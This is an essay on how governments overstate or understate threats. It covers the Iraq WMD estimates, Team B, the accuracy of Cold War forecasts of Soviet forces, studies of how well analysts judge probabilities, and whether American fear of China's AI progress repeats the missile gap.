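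Members of Congress are harder to excuse, because they could read the full classified estimate, including the dissents. Secrecy made checking inconvenient, since they had to read the estimate in a secure room and could not discuss it in public. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read past the summary, yet 77 senators and 296 representatives voted to authorise the war.

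Some of the best evidence was public. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. By 7 March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had visited 141 sites and found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. It judged that the tubes were very unlikely to be for centrifuges and established that documents about uranium from Niger were forgeries. One supposedly bore the signature of a minister who had been out of office for eleven years.

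Cheney replied on television that the IAEA had consistently underestimated Iraq. Kaufmann says the agency's record was better than that of its critics, which is true of the 1990s, but in the 1980s its inspectors failed to detect Iraq's secret enrichment work. In a December 2002 poll, Americans said by 52 to 36 per cent that they would trust the administration over the inspectors.

After the invasion, American search teams found no stockpiles or active programmes. They concluded in their 2004 final report that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons that year, although Saddam hoped to resume some of this work once sanctions ended.

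### What the inquiries found

The Senate intelligence committee reported in July 2004 that most of the estimate's major judgements either overstated the underlying intelligence or had no support in it. The committee blamed a shared assumption that Iraq had active and growing weapons programmes, which led analysts to read ambiguous evidence as confirmation. It found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts into changing their judgements.

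This contradicts Kaufmann, who had just argued that the errors did not come from the agencies and that officials had coerced analysts. He lists the CIA among those who doubted that the tubes were for centrifuges, although it was the main advocate of the centrifuge theory. His evidence of pressure is stronger. For example, he describes a White House aide who pressed a CIA expert to approve the Niger story for a presidential speech. When the expert said the story wasn't credible, the aide got him to agree that the British had reported it, and the speech attributed it to the British.

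An analyst who has given in to pressure may not admit it to a Senate committee, or even recognise it as pressure. But White House pressure does not explain why others made the same mistake. President Jacques Chirac of France, who opposed the war, also thought that Iraq probably had banned weapons. The shared presumption therefore probably explains the estimate better than pressure does, while Kaufmann is more convincing about how officials used it.

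The same committee's second report, which compared the officials' own statements with the intelligence, did not come out until June 2008, more than five years after the invasion. Several of the committee's Republican members disputed the report. The majority found that statements about Iraq's weapons generally matched the agencies' estimates but left out the disagreements and doubts. It also found that the intelligence did not support claims that Saddam had a partnership with Al Qaeda, and that the agencies' assessments contradicted suggestions that he was prepared to give terrorists weapons for an attack on the United States.

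In Britain, an inquiry led by Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, reported in July 2004 that it had found no deliberate distortion. But it concluded that the government's public dossier of September 2002 had made the strongest claims the intelligence could support and had left out warnings about how limited that intelligence was. Readers were likely to think the evidence was fuller and firmer than it was.

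Butler also found that secrecy had stopped the government's own experts from checking a claim. Brian Jones, who ran the defence intelligence branch that studied chemical weapons, objected that the dossier was too certain about Iraq's. His superiors heard that a new report settled the matter but was too sensitive to show to him or his staff. Butler thought Jones's experts should have seen the report. The intelligence service withdrew it in July 2003 because its source was unreliable. Jones later published a first-hand account of the affair.

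### Why open debate did not correct the claims

Kaufmann wanted to explain why a democracy with a free press and an opposition party did not expose weak claims before it went to war. He focuses mostly on how the administration changed the question. Until 2002, Americans had mostly argued about whether they could stop Iraq from attacking its neighbours, and most experts thought they could. The administration instead asked whether Saddam would attack Americans directly, which divided the people who had favoured containment.

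Kaufmann borrows this idea from the political scientist William Riker, who built on work by the economist Kenneth Arrow. A faction that keeps losing on one issue can win by making a second issue more important, if that issue splits its opponents. Between 1800 and 1856, American parties that represented commerce and industry won only two of fifteen presidential elections. In 1860 the Republicans won after slavery had become the main question and divided the Democrats.

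Kaufmann also argues that the White House controlled the intelligence and had more authority on foreign policy than any critic, while the press, independent experts and Democrats offered little resistance. In one study of network news, more than half of the 393 people quoted on Iraq over two weeks in early 2003 were American officials, and only 4 per cent were Americans who expressed scepticism. Kaufmann adds that the attacks of September 11 had made the public less sceptical in general. He warns that all these conditions except the attacks are normal features of American politics, so the failure could easily happen again.

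In *Selling the Market Short?*, an exchange of letters (Krebs and Kaufmann 2005), Ronald Krebs disagreed about what mattered most, putting the September 11 attacks well ahead of presidential power. After the attacks, he argued, Americans thought about what was possible rather than what was probable. Opponents of the war could say that Iraq probably had no nuclear programme, but this was a weak reply to people who were afraid that it might. He thought Democrats kept quiet because they had no argument the public would accept, even if they were not persuaded themselves.

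Duck of Minerva's *Was effective opposition to the Iraq War impossible?* (2005), a blog post by the political scientist Daniel Nexon, finds much of this convincing but points out that it risks being circular. The opposition's failure doesn't show that it had to fail, and better organised opponents might have found arguments that Krebs did not consider.

The polls also only partly fit Krebs's account. Support for an invasion reached 74 per cent in November 2001, fell to about 50 per cent by August 2002 and then rose to 66 per cent by March 2003. Fear from the attacks can explain the early peak, but the later rise began when the administration started its campaign. *From the "Red Juggernaut" to Iraqi WMD* (Cavanaugh, 2007) also discusses the early Cold War and the escalation in Vietnam as cases of threat inflation. Both took place decades before September 11, so threat inflation doesn't require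 an attack of that kind.

*Militarized Patriotism* (2007) argues that the opposition had already fallen silent in early 2002, and attributes this mainly to a form of patriotism that favours military force, rather than to presidential power or public fear. If so, publishing the dissents might not have changed much, because politicians afraid of seeming unpatriotic would have been reluctant to use them.

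Other writers doubt that the Iraq case was so unusual. In *War in Iraq*, Freedman (2004) notes that governments have long overstated their case when asking the public for sacrifices. In *Bush Did Not Simply Lie in the Run-up to the Iraq War*, Robin (2013) argues that much of what Bush said was well within the normal range of national security argument on both left and right. This makes Kaufmann's warning of a repeat more plausible, although it does not excuse officials who left out evidence they had.

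### Team B

Kaufmann suggests protecting analysts from politicians, for instance with fewer political appointees in the agencies and a longer term for the CIA's director. Governments can also ask outsiders to check the analysts' work. President Gerald Ford's administration tried this in 1976, and the outsiders' estimate was more alarming than the agencies'.

Conservative critics believed that the CIA was underestimating the Soviet Union. A board of presidential advisers proposed that outside experts examine the same secret data and write a competing assessment. Cahn, in *How We Got Oversold on Overkill*, says that the CIA's director, William Colby, refused in 1975. In 1976 President Ford faced a strong challenge from the right of his party, and Colby's successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed to the proposal. Three outside panels examined air defences, missile accuracy and strategic objectives.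 "Team B" usually means the panel on objectives, which the Harvard historian Richard Pipes led.

Team B mainly criticized American analysts for "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought as Americans did. The panel's report (U.S. Department of State, *Intelligence Report of Team B*, 1976) argues that the agencies relied too much on satellites and other technical sources and neglected what the Soviets wrote about strategy. Americans regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide and assumed the Soviets did too. Team B thought Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win such a war, and it warned that the threat might peak as early as 1980 to 1983.

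Team B's forecasts of Soviet weapons were often too high. According to Cahn, it expected the Soviets to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had 235. The gap may be partly due to Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev's 1979 promise not to build more than 30 a year. Cahn also reports that when Team B found no sign of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines, it took this as a hint that one might exist. She was hardly neutral, since she had been an arms-control official under President Carter and was writing an opinion article. But Team B's argument about the submarine system is as hard to disprove as the Air Force's claim that the Soviets were hiding missiles in monasteries.

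Team B's defenders say that its job was to challenge assumptions rather than count bombers. An introduction to a modern reprint of the report credits it with changing how the CIA assessed the Soviet threat and with identifying mistakes that analysts still make. The agencies had underestimated how many missiles the Soviets would deploy in the late 1960s, so the critics had some reason to be suspicious. Mirror-imaging is a real error, but it does not always make a threat look smaller, and it may have helped raise the Air Force's estimates during the missile gap.

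Later evidence mostly contradicted Team B's view of Soviet aims. A 1995 study for the Pentagon drew on interviews with former Soviet officials and officers. It concluded that American analysts had overestimated how aggressive Soviet leaders were and underestimated how much they feared nuclear war.

A more basic problem was that the exercise was designed to look for error in only one direction. Team B was told to see whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more threatening than the agencies thought. Nobody asked another panel to argue that they were less threatening. Krishna and Morgan's result suggests that a second adviser with an opposite bias is useful, and the agencies arguably did lean towards reassurance, as Team B claimed. But a reader could not tell whether Team B was correcting a bias or adding a larger one.

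Secrecy made this worse because most people could hear the panel's conclusions but could not examine the evidence. The reports were highly classified, but Pipes and two other members took leading roles in the Committee on the Present Danger, a private group that warned the public about a Soviet drive for dominance. Cahn argues that the panel's work shaped the later claim about a "window of vulnerability".

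### Whether officials lead public fear or follow it

Mueller thinks officials respond to public fear more than they create it, whereas most of these explanations assume that officials frighten an otherwise calm public. People ignore many of the warnings they hear. Many Americans, for example, are largely unmoved by even apocalyptic warnings about climate change. When people do want to be afraid, he argues, officials can do little to calm them.

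His best evidence is the timing of public fear. The share of Americans who named terrorism as the country's most important problem was zero on 10 September 2001 and 46 per cent two days later, before any official campaign could have had much effect. Soon after September 11, more than 70 per cent thought another large attack was likely, and about as many thought so in 2017, although officials had become less alarmist and the press paid less attention. About 40 per cent of Americans considered domestic communists a great danger in 1954, and 30 per cent still did in the mid-1970s, when the press had stopped writing about them.

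This shows that fear can last without constant warnings, but officials may still have helped create it. J. Edgar Hoover, the widely admired director of the FBI, had spent years telling Americans that communists were secretly at work throughout the country, and people may have kept believing him. Airport searches may also have reminded travellers of terrorism long after politicians had stopped talking about it.

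Iraq fits Mueller's view in part. Kaufmann cites polls from February 2002 onward in which at least 55 per cent of Americans believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. By late August, at least 45 per cent believed that Saddam had helped with the September 11 attacks. The administration's main campaign was only just beginning, so it had a willing audience, although officials had been linking Iraq to terrorism since the winter. But support for an invasion had been falling for months until the campaign began. Mueller himself says that fear made such wars possible more than it caused them. The public wanted protection from terrorists, and the proposal to provide it by invading Iraq came from the administration.

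Mueller also argues that critics tend to attack a security policy's excesses without questioning its premise. Eisenhower privately doubted that the Soviets wanted a general war. After hearing a gloomy report on the Soviet threat in 1959, he asked to enter "a minority report of one". In public he criticised the "military-industrial complex" instead, and only as he was leaving office. Congress was similarly cautious about Iraq in 2002. More than 130 members attended the main hearings between July and October, and according to Kaufmann none questioned the administration's claims about Saddam's intentions or his nuclear programme.

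## How often official estimates were too high and how often too low

Most of the estimates described so far were too high, but scholars studied them largely for that reason, so these cases cannot show how common overestimates are. The missile gap, an overestimate, caused a political crisis and later an embarrassment, but hardly anyone outside government noticed when the agencies underestimated Soviet uranium production. A fairer test compares every forecast on a subject with the outcome. American forecasts of Soviet forces suit this test well, because the agencies made them every year, usually gave numbers, and could later count the weapons.

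Garthoff lists nine lesser errors from the 1950s. The agencies overestimated Soviet atomic bombs, submarines, aircraft carriers, all-weather fighters and, late in the decade, military manpower. They underestimated military spending, medium bombers, uranium production and, early in the decade, manpower. Five overestimates and four underestimates are about what one would expect from honest mistakes. Garthoff thinks none had much influence on policy.

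American estimates of Soviet military manpower were sometimes too low and sometimes too high because analysts barely changed them. The Soviet armed forces grew from under 4 million in 1948 to nearly 6 million in 1952–53, then shrank to around 4 million by the late 1950s. The American estimates stayed between 4 and 4.5 million. In January 1960 Khrushchev announced that he had 3.6 million men, when the American figure was 4.3 million. Allen Dulles ordered a new study, and CIA analysts pressed the military services to justify their numbers, which they often could not do. By May all the agencies agreed that Khrushchev's figure was "substantially correct".

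### Weapons aimed at Europe

The largest underestimates were of the medium bombers and medium-range missiles that the Soviets aimed mainly at Europe and Asia, and of the ICBMs they built after the missile gap had ended.

| Soviet force | Date of forecast | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium bombers | 1954–57 | about 700 by 1958 | more than 1,400 by 1960 |
| Medium- and intermediate-range missile launchers | 1960 | 250 by mid-1961, then no growth | 709 at the peak |
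| ICBM launchers | October 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| ICBM launchers | October 1965 | 500–1,000 by mid-1975 | 1,601 |
| ICBM launchers | October 1966 | 800–1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

The agencies underestimated Soviet medium bombers at the same time as the bomber gap. They expected roughly 1,450 heavy and medium bombers in total, and the Soviets ended up with roughly 1,600. Although the agencies were nearly right about the size of the force, they badly misjudged what the Soviets wanted it for.

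Missile estimates also erred in both directions. In 1960 the CIA forecast about 300 more ICBMs for mid-1963 than the Soviets turned out to have, but by March 1963 the Soviets had completed about 350 more medium- and intermediate-range launchers than the agencies had expected. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), the nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter pointed out that the two errors roughly cancelled out, and he blamed American ethnocentrism for both.

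Garthoff similarly says the main problem was a mistaken view of what the Soviets thought they needed, rather than missing information. The United States and its allies had nuclear weapons close to Soviet territory, so Soviet leaders had good reason to care about targets in Europe. But American estimators called the forces around the Soviet border "peripheral", and in 1963 they admitted they had difficulty understanding why Moscow gave these forces such priority. They suggested Soviet strategic thinking was behind the times.

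This explanation fits the pattern well, since one assumption can account for both an overestimate and an underestimate of the same air force. But it is incomplete, because British analysts also did relatively badly on these missiles, and they presumably did not regard Europe as peripheral.

### The build-up after the missile gap

The agencies cut their ICBM forecasts sharply in September 1961. The forecasts remained slightly too high for another year and then became much too low. CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* says that the agencies' underestimates of ICBM launchers in the 1960s were off by about as many launchers as their earlier overestimates. The later errors were smaller as a share of the Soviet force. The CIA's 1960 forecast for mid-1963 was more than four times the true number, while the top of the agencies' 1964 range was about half the true number.

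Better satellites did not prevent this, because they could show only what the Soviets had already started to build. According to Wohlstetter, the Soviets generally finished a launcher about a year and a half after starting it. The agencies' forecasts for the next year or two were accurate, but beyond that they had to guess what Soviet leaders wanted.

American analysts guessed that the Soviets wanted a force just large enough to deter an attack, which a few hundred well-protected missiles could do. In 1964 they said, without dissent, that they did not expect the Soviet Union to try to match the total number of American missiles and bombers. Garthoff finds this hard to understand, because the United States also said it mainly wanted deterrence, yet it was building more than 1,000 ICBMs. The analysts were assuming that the Soviets held an American theory about how many missiles a country needs,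 even though the American government had not followed that theory itself.

The Air Force's dissent is the best evidence against explaining these errors by budgets. In 1964 it forecast 600 to 900 ICBMs by mid-1970, compared with the other agencies' 400 to 700. Even its highest figure was 471 below the true number. If the Air Force had simply been inflating the threat to get money for its own missiles, it could easily have given a higher forecast, as it had in 1960.

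Low estimates also contributed to later alarm. Garthoff thinks that because officials had underestimated the Soviet build-up, they worried about it more in the late 1960s and 1970s and reconsidered Soviet aims. This led to what he calls a second missile gap scare, the fear of a "window of vulnerability".

### Wohlstetter's count

In the early 1970s, critics of American defence policy often said that the Pentagon invariably overestimated Soviet forces, bought weapons to match the estimate, and so drove the Soviets to buy more. Wohlstetter tested the first of these claims. He collected every long-range forecast of Soviet missiles and bombers in the secretary of defence's annual statements from 1962 to 1972, and compared those he could check with what the Soviets had deployed. He left out short-term forecasts, which were mostly counts of launchers already under construction. There were 51 forecasts,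 each with a low and a high figure.

| | ICBMs | Submarine-launched missiles | Heavy bombers | Medium bombers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of forecasts | 11 | 15 | 14 | 11 |
| Forecasts whose midpoint was too high | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Forecasts whose high figure was above the true number | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Midpoint as a share of the true number, on average | 67% | 74% | 91% | 77% |

Even these averages understate the forecasters' errors, because many of the missiles already existed when the forecast was made. Wohlstetter therefore also compared the growth officials expected with the actual growth. On average, the ICBM force grew three times as much as the midpoint forecast, and the submarine missile force twice as much.

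He chose a sensible source, because if officials were inflating the threat anywhere, they should have been doing it in these forecasts. The secretaries used them to justify their budgets, and said that their high figures were above the highest in the intelligence estimates.

The results refute the claim that officials always overestimated Soviet forces, but they do not show that officials usually underestimated them. All 11 ICBM forecasts concerned the same build-up, so they were closer to one repeated mistake than 11 independent ones. The count also begins in 1962, just after the missile gap. Had it begun in 1957, the ICBM column would have included some of the largest overestimates on record. Wohlstetter knew this, and regarded the missile gap as a brief exception. He thought that officials overestimate at some times, underestimate at others, and occasionally get it right, which is a much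 more moderate view than people sometimes attribute to him.

Wohlstetter also counted only offensive weapons, so his table omits one of the largest overestimates of the period. In the late 1960s, American intelligence estimates allowed for as many as 7,000 Soviet anti-missile launchers. The Soviets deployed such a system only around Moscow, and agreements in 1972 and 1974 limited each country to 100 launchers. The overestimate mattered a great deal because expecting Soviet missile defences gave the United States a reason to put several warheads on each missile.

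Counting launchers is also a poor way to tell who was ahead. Garthoff notes that by the time the Soviets had overtaken the United States in missiles and bombers in 1973, they were falling further behind in warheads. In 1980 the United States had 9,200 warheads and the Soviet Union had 6,000.

The Arms Control Association's *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* credits Wohlstetter's articles with fuelling a national debate on nuclear policy. Paul Warnke, a former Pentagon official, replied in 1975 with *Apes on a Treadmill*, which argued that the United States and the Soviet Union were imitating each other and that the United States should try restraint. That argument does not depend on overestimates, since a country can copy its rival's weapons even if it counts them correctly. Wohlstetter denied that a larger threat estimate always leads to more spending. Robert McNamara, for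 example, had argued against a large American missile defence partly because he expected the Soviets to be able to overwhelm it.

McNamara made many of the 51 forecasts, and low figures may have suited him because he was resisting requests for more missiles. But the intelligence agencies' own forecasts were low too, so his interests cannot be the main explanation. Wohlstetter suggests that officials overcorrected because they were so embarrassed by the missile gap, and that they assumed the Soviets shared the American view that about 200 missiles were enough.

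### The CIA's reviews of its own forecasts

The CIA itself twice reviewed how accurate the strategic estimates had been. Both reviews were secret at the time, but *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Union, 1947-1991* (Haines and Leggett 2001) reprints their main findings.

Robert Hewitt and two colleagues wrote the first in February 1976, when the critics who wanted Team B were accusing the agencies of complacency. They compared the estimates of 1966 to 1975 with what was known by 1976. The agencies had usually identified new Soviet weapons soon after testing began and well before they entered service. They were worse at forecasting how many the Soviets would deploy, and their main failure was not foreseeing how large the ICBM force would become. Hewitt and his colleagues thought estimators had paid too much attention to the obstacles the Soviets faced and too little to the political and military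 pressure in Moscow to keep building.

They also found overestimates. The estimators had wrongly expected missile defences beyond Moscow, partly because the Soviets had deployed expensive but flawed defences before. In assessing the threat to American land-based missiles, the estimators expected Soviet missiles to become accurate sooner than they did, but underestimated how much weight and how many warheads those missiles would carry.

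The 1976 review concluded that the estimates of the 1960s had failed to convey how determined the Soviets were. The criticism was fair, but it was a poor guide to the next decade. Garthoff writes that Soviet leaders had just slowed the growth of military spending and did not speed it up again for nine years.

The second review, from April 1989, compared the agencies' published forecasts with the forces the Soviets built. It found that the number of missiles and bombers had become easy to predict in the 1970s, because arms control agreements limited it. The speed at which the Soviets replaced old weapons was the hardest thing to forecast. In 1975 the agencies expected the Soviets to replace more than 90 per cent of their missiles and bombers by 1985, but the Soviets replaced less than 60 per cent.

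The agencies overestimated this speed in every annual estimate from 1974 to 1986. Each estimate gave several projections, which assumed high, moderate or low Soviet effort, and even the low projections were too high. The agencies also predicted when 17 new weapon systems would enter service. They were right about six, too early for ten and too late for one. If errors were equally likely in either direction, at least ten of the eleven wrong dates would be too early only about one time in 170.

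Like Wohlstetter's figures, this calculation somewhat overstates the case, because the same assumptions affected many of the dates. The CIA gave three reasons for the early dates: analysts had misunderstood what the Soviets wanted, arms control had slowed some programmes, and others had run into technical trouble. It added that analysts had overestimated the pace of deployment because they based their estimates on the rapid build-up of the late 1960s, a pace the Soviets never came close to again. These are all honest errors, but an internal review was perhaps unlikely to mention budgets or political pressure, so their absence is weak evidence that they played no part.

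In the mid-1970s the agencies forecast the total number of Soviet warheads quite well, but only because two errors offset each other. They expected too many new missiles, and about half the right number of warheads on each submarine missile. The CIA recommended comparing each new forecast with all those of the previous ten years. Analysts who checked only the latest one would keep making small corrections without noticing that they had been wrong in the same direction for a decade.

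### How well analysts judge probabilities

Besides forecasting weapons, intelligence agencies predict what governments will do, and some of those predictions have been badly wrong. In 1962, for example, the American agencies unanimously concluded that the Soviets probably would not put long-range missiles in Cuba. But a few well-known failures don't show how accurate analysts usually are.

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, examined a much larger sample of 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made between March 2005 and December 2011, mostly about the Middle East and Africa. In the internal version of their reports, the analysts gave each forecast a numerical probability, such as a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Outside experts then determined whether each event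 had happened.

The analysts put the probability on the correct side of 50 per cent in 94 per cent of cases. They were also well calibrated, meaning that events they called 75 per cent likely happened about three-quarters of the time. When they erred, they were underconfident, and more so on difficult questions and on those important to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes think this is because analysts have to defend their judgements to sceptical managers and readers, and know that mistakes on important questions have serious consequences.

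Underconfidence is a mild fault that makes analysts overstate unlikely dangers and understate likely ones. When Mandel and Barnes adjusted the forecasts to fit the outcomes, they moved a probability of 25 per cent to 10 per cent, and one of 75 per cent to 90 per cent. An analyst who gives a 25 per cent chance of war when the true chance is 10 per cent has inflated the threat, even if he is only being cautious. Across all the forecasts, however, the average probability almost exactly matched how often the events happened, so these analysts were not generally biased towards predicting that events would happen.

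About a fifth of the numerical forecasts were too vague to score, and some others used words such as "might" that the analysts could not turn into numbers. Accuracy remained good when Mandel and Barnes counted these as uncertain. More importantly, many of the events were not dangers, so the study does not directly test whether analysts exaggerate threats. These analysts also had no weapons purchases to justify. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), scored 2,013 forecasts expressed in words such as "likely" and again found that they were well calibrated but underconfident.

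Jeffrey Friedman's 2025 study, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found nearly the opposite among a broader group, whose members were heavily overconfident. He asked almost 2,000 national security officials from more than 40 NATO members and partner countries to estimate the chances that various statements about world affairs were true, and collected more than 60,000 answers. Statements that the officials gave a 90 per cent chance of being true were true less than 60 per cent of the time.

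The officials also tended to think that whatever they were asked about was true. Some estimated the chance of one possibility and others the chance of its opposite. The two average estimates should have added up to 100 per cent but came to more. This tendency could inflate threats even if nobody had a motive to exaggerate, since people in security institutions spend much more time asking whether a danger exists than whether it doesn't.

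The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Canadian analysts were specialists who researched their own regions and had their work reviewed, whereas the officials in Friedman's study answered quickly and alone, often on subjects they did not work on. Research and review probably help a good deal. But officials like those in Friedman's study also read intelligence reports and decide what to do about them, and they may read more certainty into the reports than the analysts expressed.

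### Institutions that gain from reassurance

Some institutions have an interest in making a danger look small. The US Atomic Energy Commission is the clearest case. Congress created it in 1946 to make nuclear weapons, and in 1954 told it to both promote and regulate civilian nuclear power. From 1951 it exploded bombs in the Nevada desert, and it was also the main authority on whether the fallout was safe.

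The Atomic Energy Commission consistently told people living near the Nevada test site that its nuclear testing was safe. A 1957 booklet advised them not to worry about fallout. When ranchers in the region lost several thousand sheep after a series of tests in 1953, the commission blamed poor feed and cold weather. The ranchers sued and lost. In 1982 the judge who had ruled against them concluded that the government had deceived his court, but an appeals court overturned that ruling.

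Some of the reassurance was probably honest. In the early 1950s, scientists focused mainly on radiation from outside the body and on strontium, which collects in bones. They paid too little attention to radioactive iodine, which fell on pasture and reached children through cows' milk. The National Cancer Institute later estimated that iodine from the Nevada tests would cause between about 11,000 and 212,000 extra cases of thyroid cancer. The range is wide because nobody measured most of the doses at the time.

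But missing evidence is only part of the explanation. The commission warned film manufacturers about fallout in advance so that they could protect their film, but it did not warn dairy farmers or parents. In February 1955, Commissioner Thomas Murray told his colleagues that they must let nothing interfere with that year's tests. In the early 1960s, Harold Knapp, a scientist on the commission's staff, calculated that some children had received high doses of radioactive iodine, and some of his superiors resisted publishing his work.

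The commission behaved similarly with reactors. In 1964 and 1965 its experts updated an earlier study of the worst possible accident and found that such an accident could kill up to 45,000 people. The commission did not release the results until 1973. Congress abolished the commission the following year and gave the regulation of nuclear power to a separate agency.

As a security institution, the commission had a strong interest in stressing the Soviet danger that its weapons were meant to counter. It played down only the danger it was creating itself. The same interest can therefore lead an institution to exaggerate one danger and understate another.

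A military command may even have reason to understate the enemy's strength. In 1967 the American command in Saigon was telling the public that it was winning the Vietnam War. Sam Adams, a CIA analyst, thought the communist forces were far larger than the official figure of just under 300,000, mainly because that figure undercounted part-time militia. In August the deputy commander, Creighton Abrams, warned that if the command published a total above 400,000, the press would draw a gloomy conclusion. The CIA gave way to the command in September, and the estimate that November left the militia out of the total. Historians still disagree about how much the militia mattered in battle, but Abrams was clearly considering publicity as well as military value.

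### Which explanation fits which errors

Institutional interest explains the commission's reassurances and the Saigon figures best, because in both cases one organisation controlled most of the evidence and would have suffered directly from publishing a higher figure. It also explains well why the Air Force's forecasts of Soviet missiles were usually higher than everyone else's. It is a much weaker explanation of errors that all the agencies shared, especially the low ICBM forecasts of the 1960s, which ran against the Air Force's interest.

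Missing evidence explains why the errors were large, but not why they were in one direction. Analysts who did not know what the Soviets would build had to make assumptions. They assumed that the Soviets shared American priorities, so they expected too many intercontinental weapons and too few medium-range ones. This kind of projection can make a threat look larger or smaller than it is.

Forecasts overestimated Soviet missile forces until 1961, underestimated them for most of the 1960s, and from 1974 overestimated how quickly the Soviets would modernise them. Wohlstetter's idea of overcorrection seems to fit this sequence, but analysts who simply expected the recent past to continue would have made much the same errors after 1961. They would have expected few missiles when the Soviets had built few, and rapid change after the Soviets had built many. The 1989 review supports this simpler explanation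 for the later errors, and the manpower estimates show how long analysts could keep a figure after the facts had changed. The missile gap needs another explanation, because in 1957 the Soviets had no ICBM force for analysts to extrapolate from.

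## Whether fear of China's AI repeats the missile gap

Soviet missile numbers alarmed Americans mostly because Americans compared them with their own. American arguments about AI now rest on a similar comparison with China. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI developers to slow down, but added that American companies can slow only as far as their lead over China allows. Qian examines this condition in detail in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Anyone who thinks the lead is small or already gone can use the condition to object to slowing down at all.

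*Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle 2026) argues that this objection misreads Beijing's capabilities. If the analogy in the title holds, we should find people who gain from the claim and measurements that contradict it. Such people are easy to find, but the measurements contradict only the claim's more extreme versions.

### What the promoters of the race wanted

American fear of losing an AI race dates from 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American companies used this fear. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Facebook was in trouble over its users' personal data, told the Senate that if it restricted innovations such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

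Military contractors wanted the government to spend more on AI. Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale won a $249 million contract in 2022, and Palantir, which had also pressed for a larger budget, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. AI was becoming much more useful in those years, so the budget might well have grown anyway.

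Investors could also gain from fear of China's AI. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy. He then started a fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion.

The people who invoke the race disagree about what to do. At an event covered in Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025), Amodei called selling advanced chips to China "mortgaging our future". Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, wanted controls on the best chips but also saw an opportunity to spread American technology abroad. Senator Ted Cruz put beating China ahead of regulation. Each position suits somebody's interests, but motives are as hard to establish here as they were in the Pentagon. Chip controls hold back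 Anthropic's Chinese competitors, for example, yet Amodei also wants American companies to slow down, which would probably cost his company money.

According to the AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0*, people with industry motives have used arms-race talk the most since the mid-2010s, mostly to resist regulation. Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024 fit this description. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) finds that industry witnesses at these hearings often linked unfettered AI development to protecting American values, and that a number of senators then repeated the link.

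Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked on the research behind the Transformer article, goes further and concludes that "US-associated actors" have constructed and promoted almost all of the story of a race to superintelligence and lasting dominance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes this passage. An article in The Wire China similarly describes the race as one between American companies, with Chinese AI as the justification.

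This is mostly convincing but a little too strong. Kyle Chan testified to a House committee in April 2026 that the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba also talk about achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. But he thought Chinese policymakers and most of the industry cared more about other goals, such as making models efficient.

### What intelligence and defence writers claim

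The US intelligence agencies are more restrained than Wang or Aschenbrenner. In their Annual Threat Assessment of March 2026, they describe China as "the most capable competitor" to the United States in AI and warn that the "robust progress" of other powers is challenging American advantages, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, reports that the agencies expect China to try to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030, which suggests they think the United States still leads.

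As with Iraq, the more alarming claims come from politicians rather than from the agencies' text. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this". Svab (2026), in *Is America Winning The AI Race?*, consulted ten experts in defence and cybersecurity for The Epoch Times, a newspaper fiercely critical of the Chinese government. Most thought the United States was ahead in models, chips and computing power, and that the situation was probably less apocalyptic than Bessent suggested.

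The assessment's own reasoning is open to question, though. It attributes China's rapid adoption of AI to a large talent pool, extensive data, government funding and foreign partnerships. Qian argues that people often mistake resources like these for capabilities:

- Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.
- Chinese makes up only about 1.1 per cent of web content, so companies in both countries train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet.
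- China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it cannot turn the surplus into computing without advanced chips, which it lacks.

Air Force analysts made a similar mistake when they estimated the number of bombers from the size of a factory floor. Still, Qian's objections concern the most advanced models, while the assessment's sentence is about adoption, where talent and money may matter more.

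Defence writers' best case also concerns adoption. The Cipher Brief article argues that a lead of a few months means little to a military, because armed forces take years to absorb new technology. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the publication that once models are "good enough", the advantage goes to whoever deploys them faster. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) suggests that China "may already be years ahead" in deployment, and an article in the Daily Caller (2025) claims that China is winning on price and scale. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five races, including one to bring AI into national security organisations.

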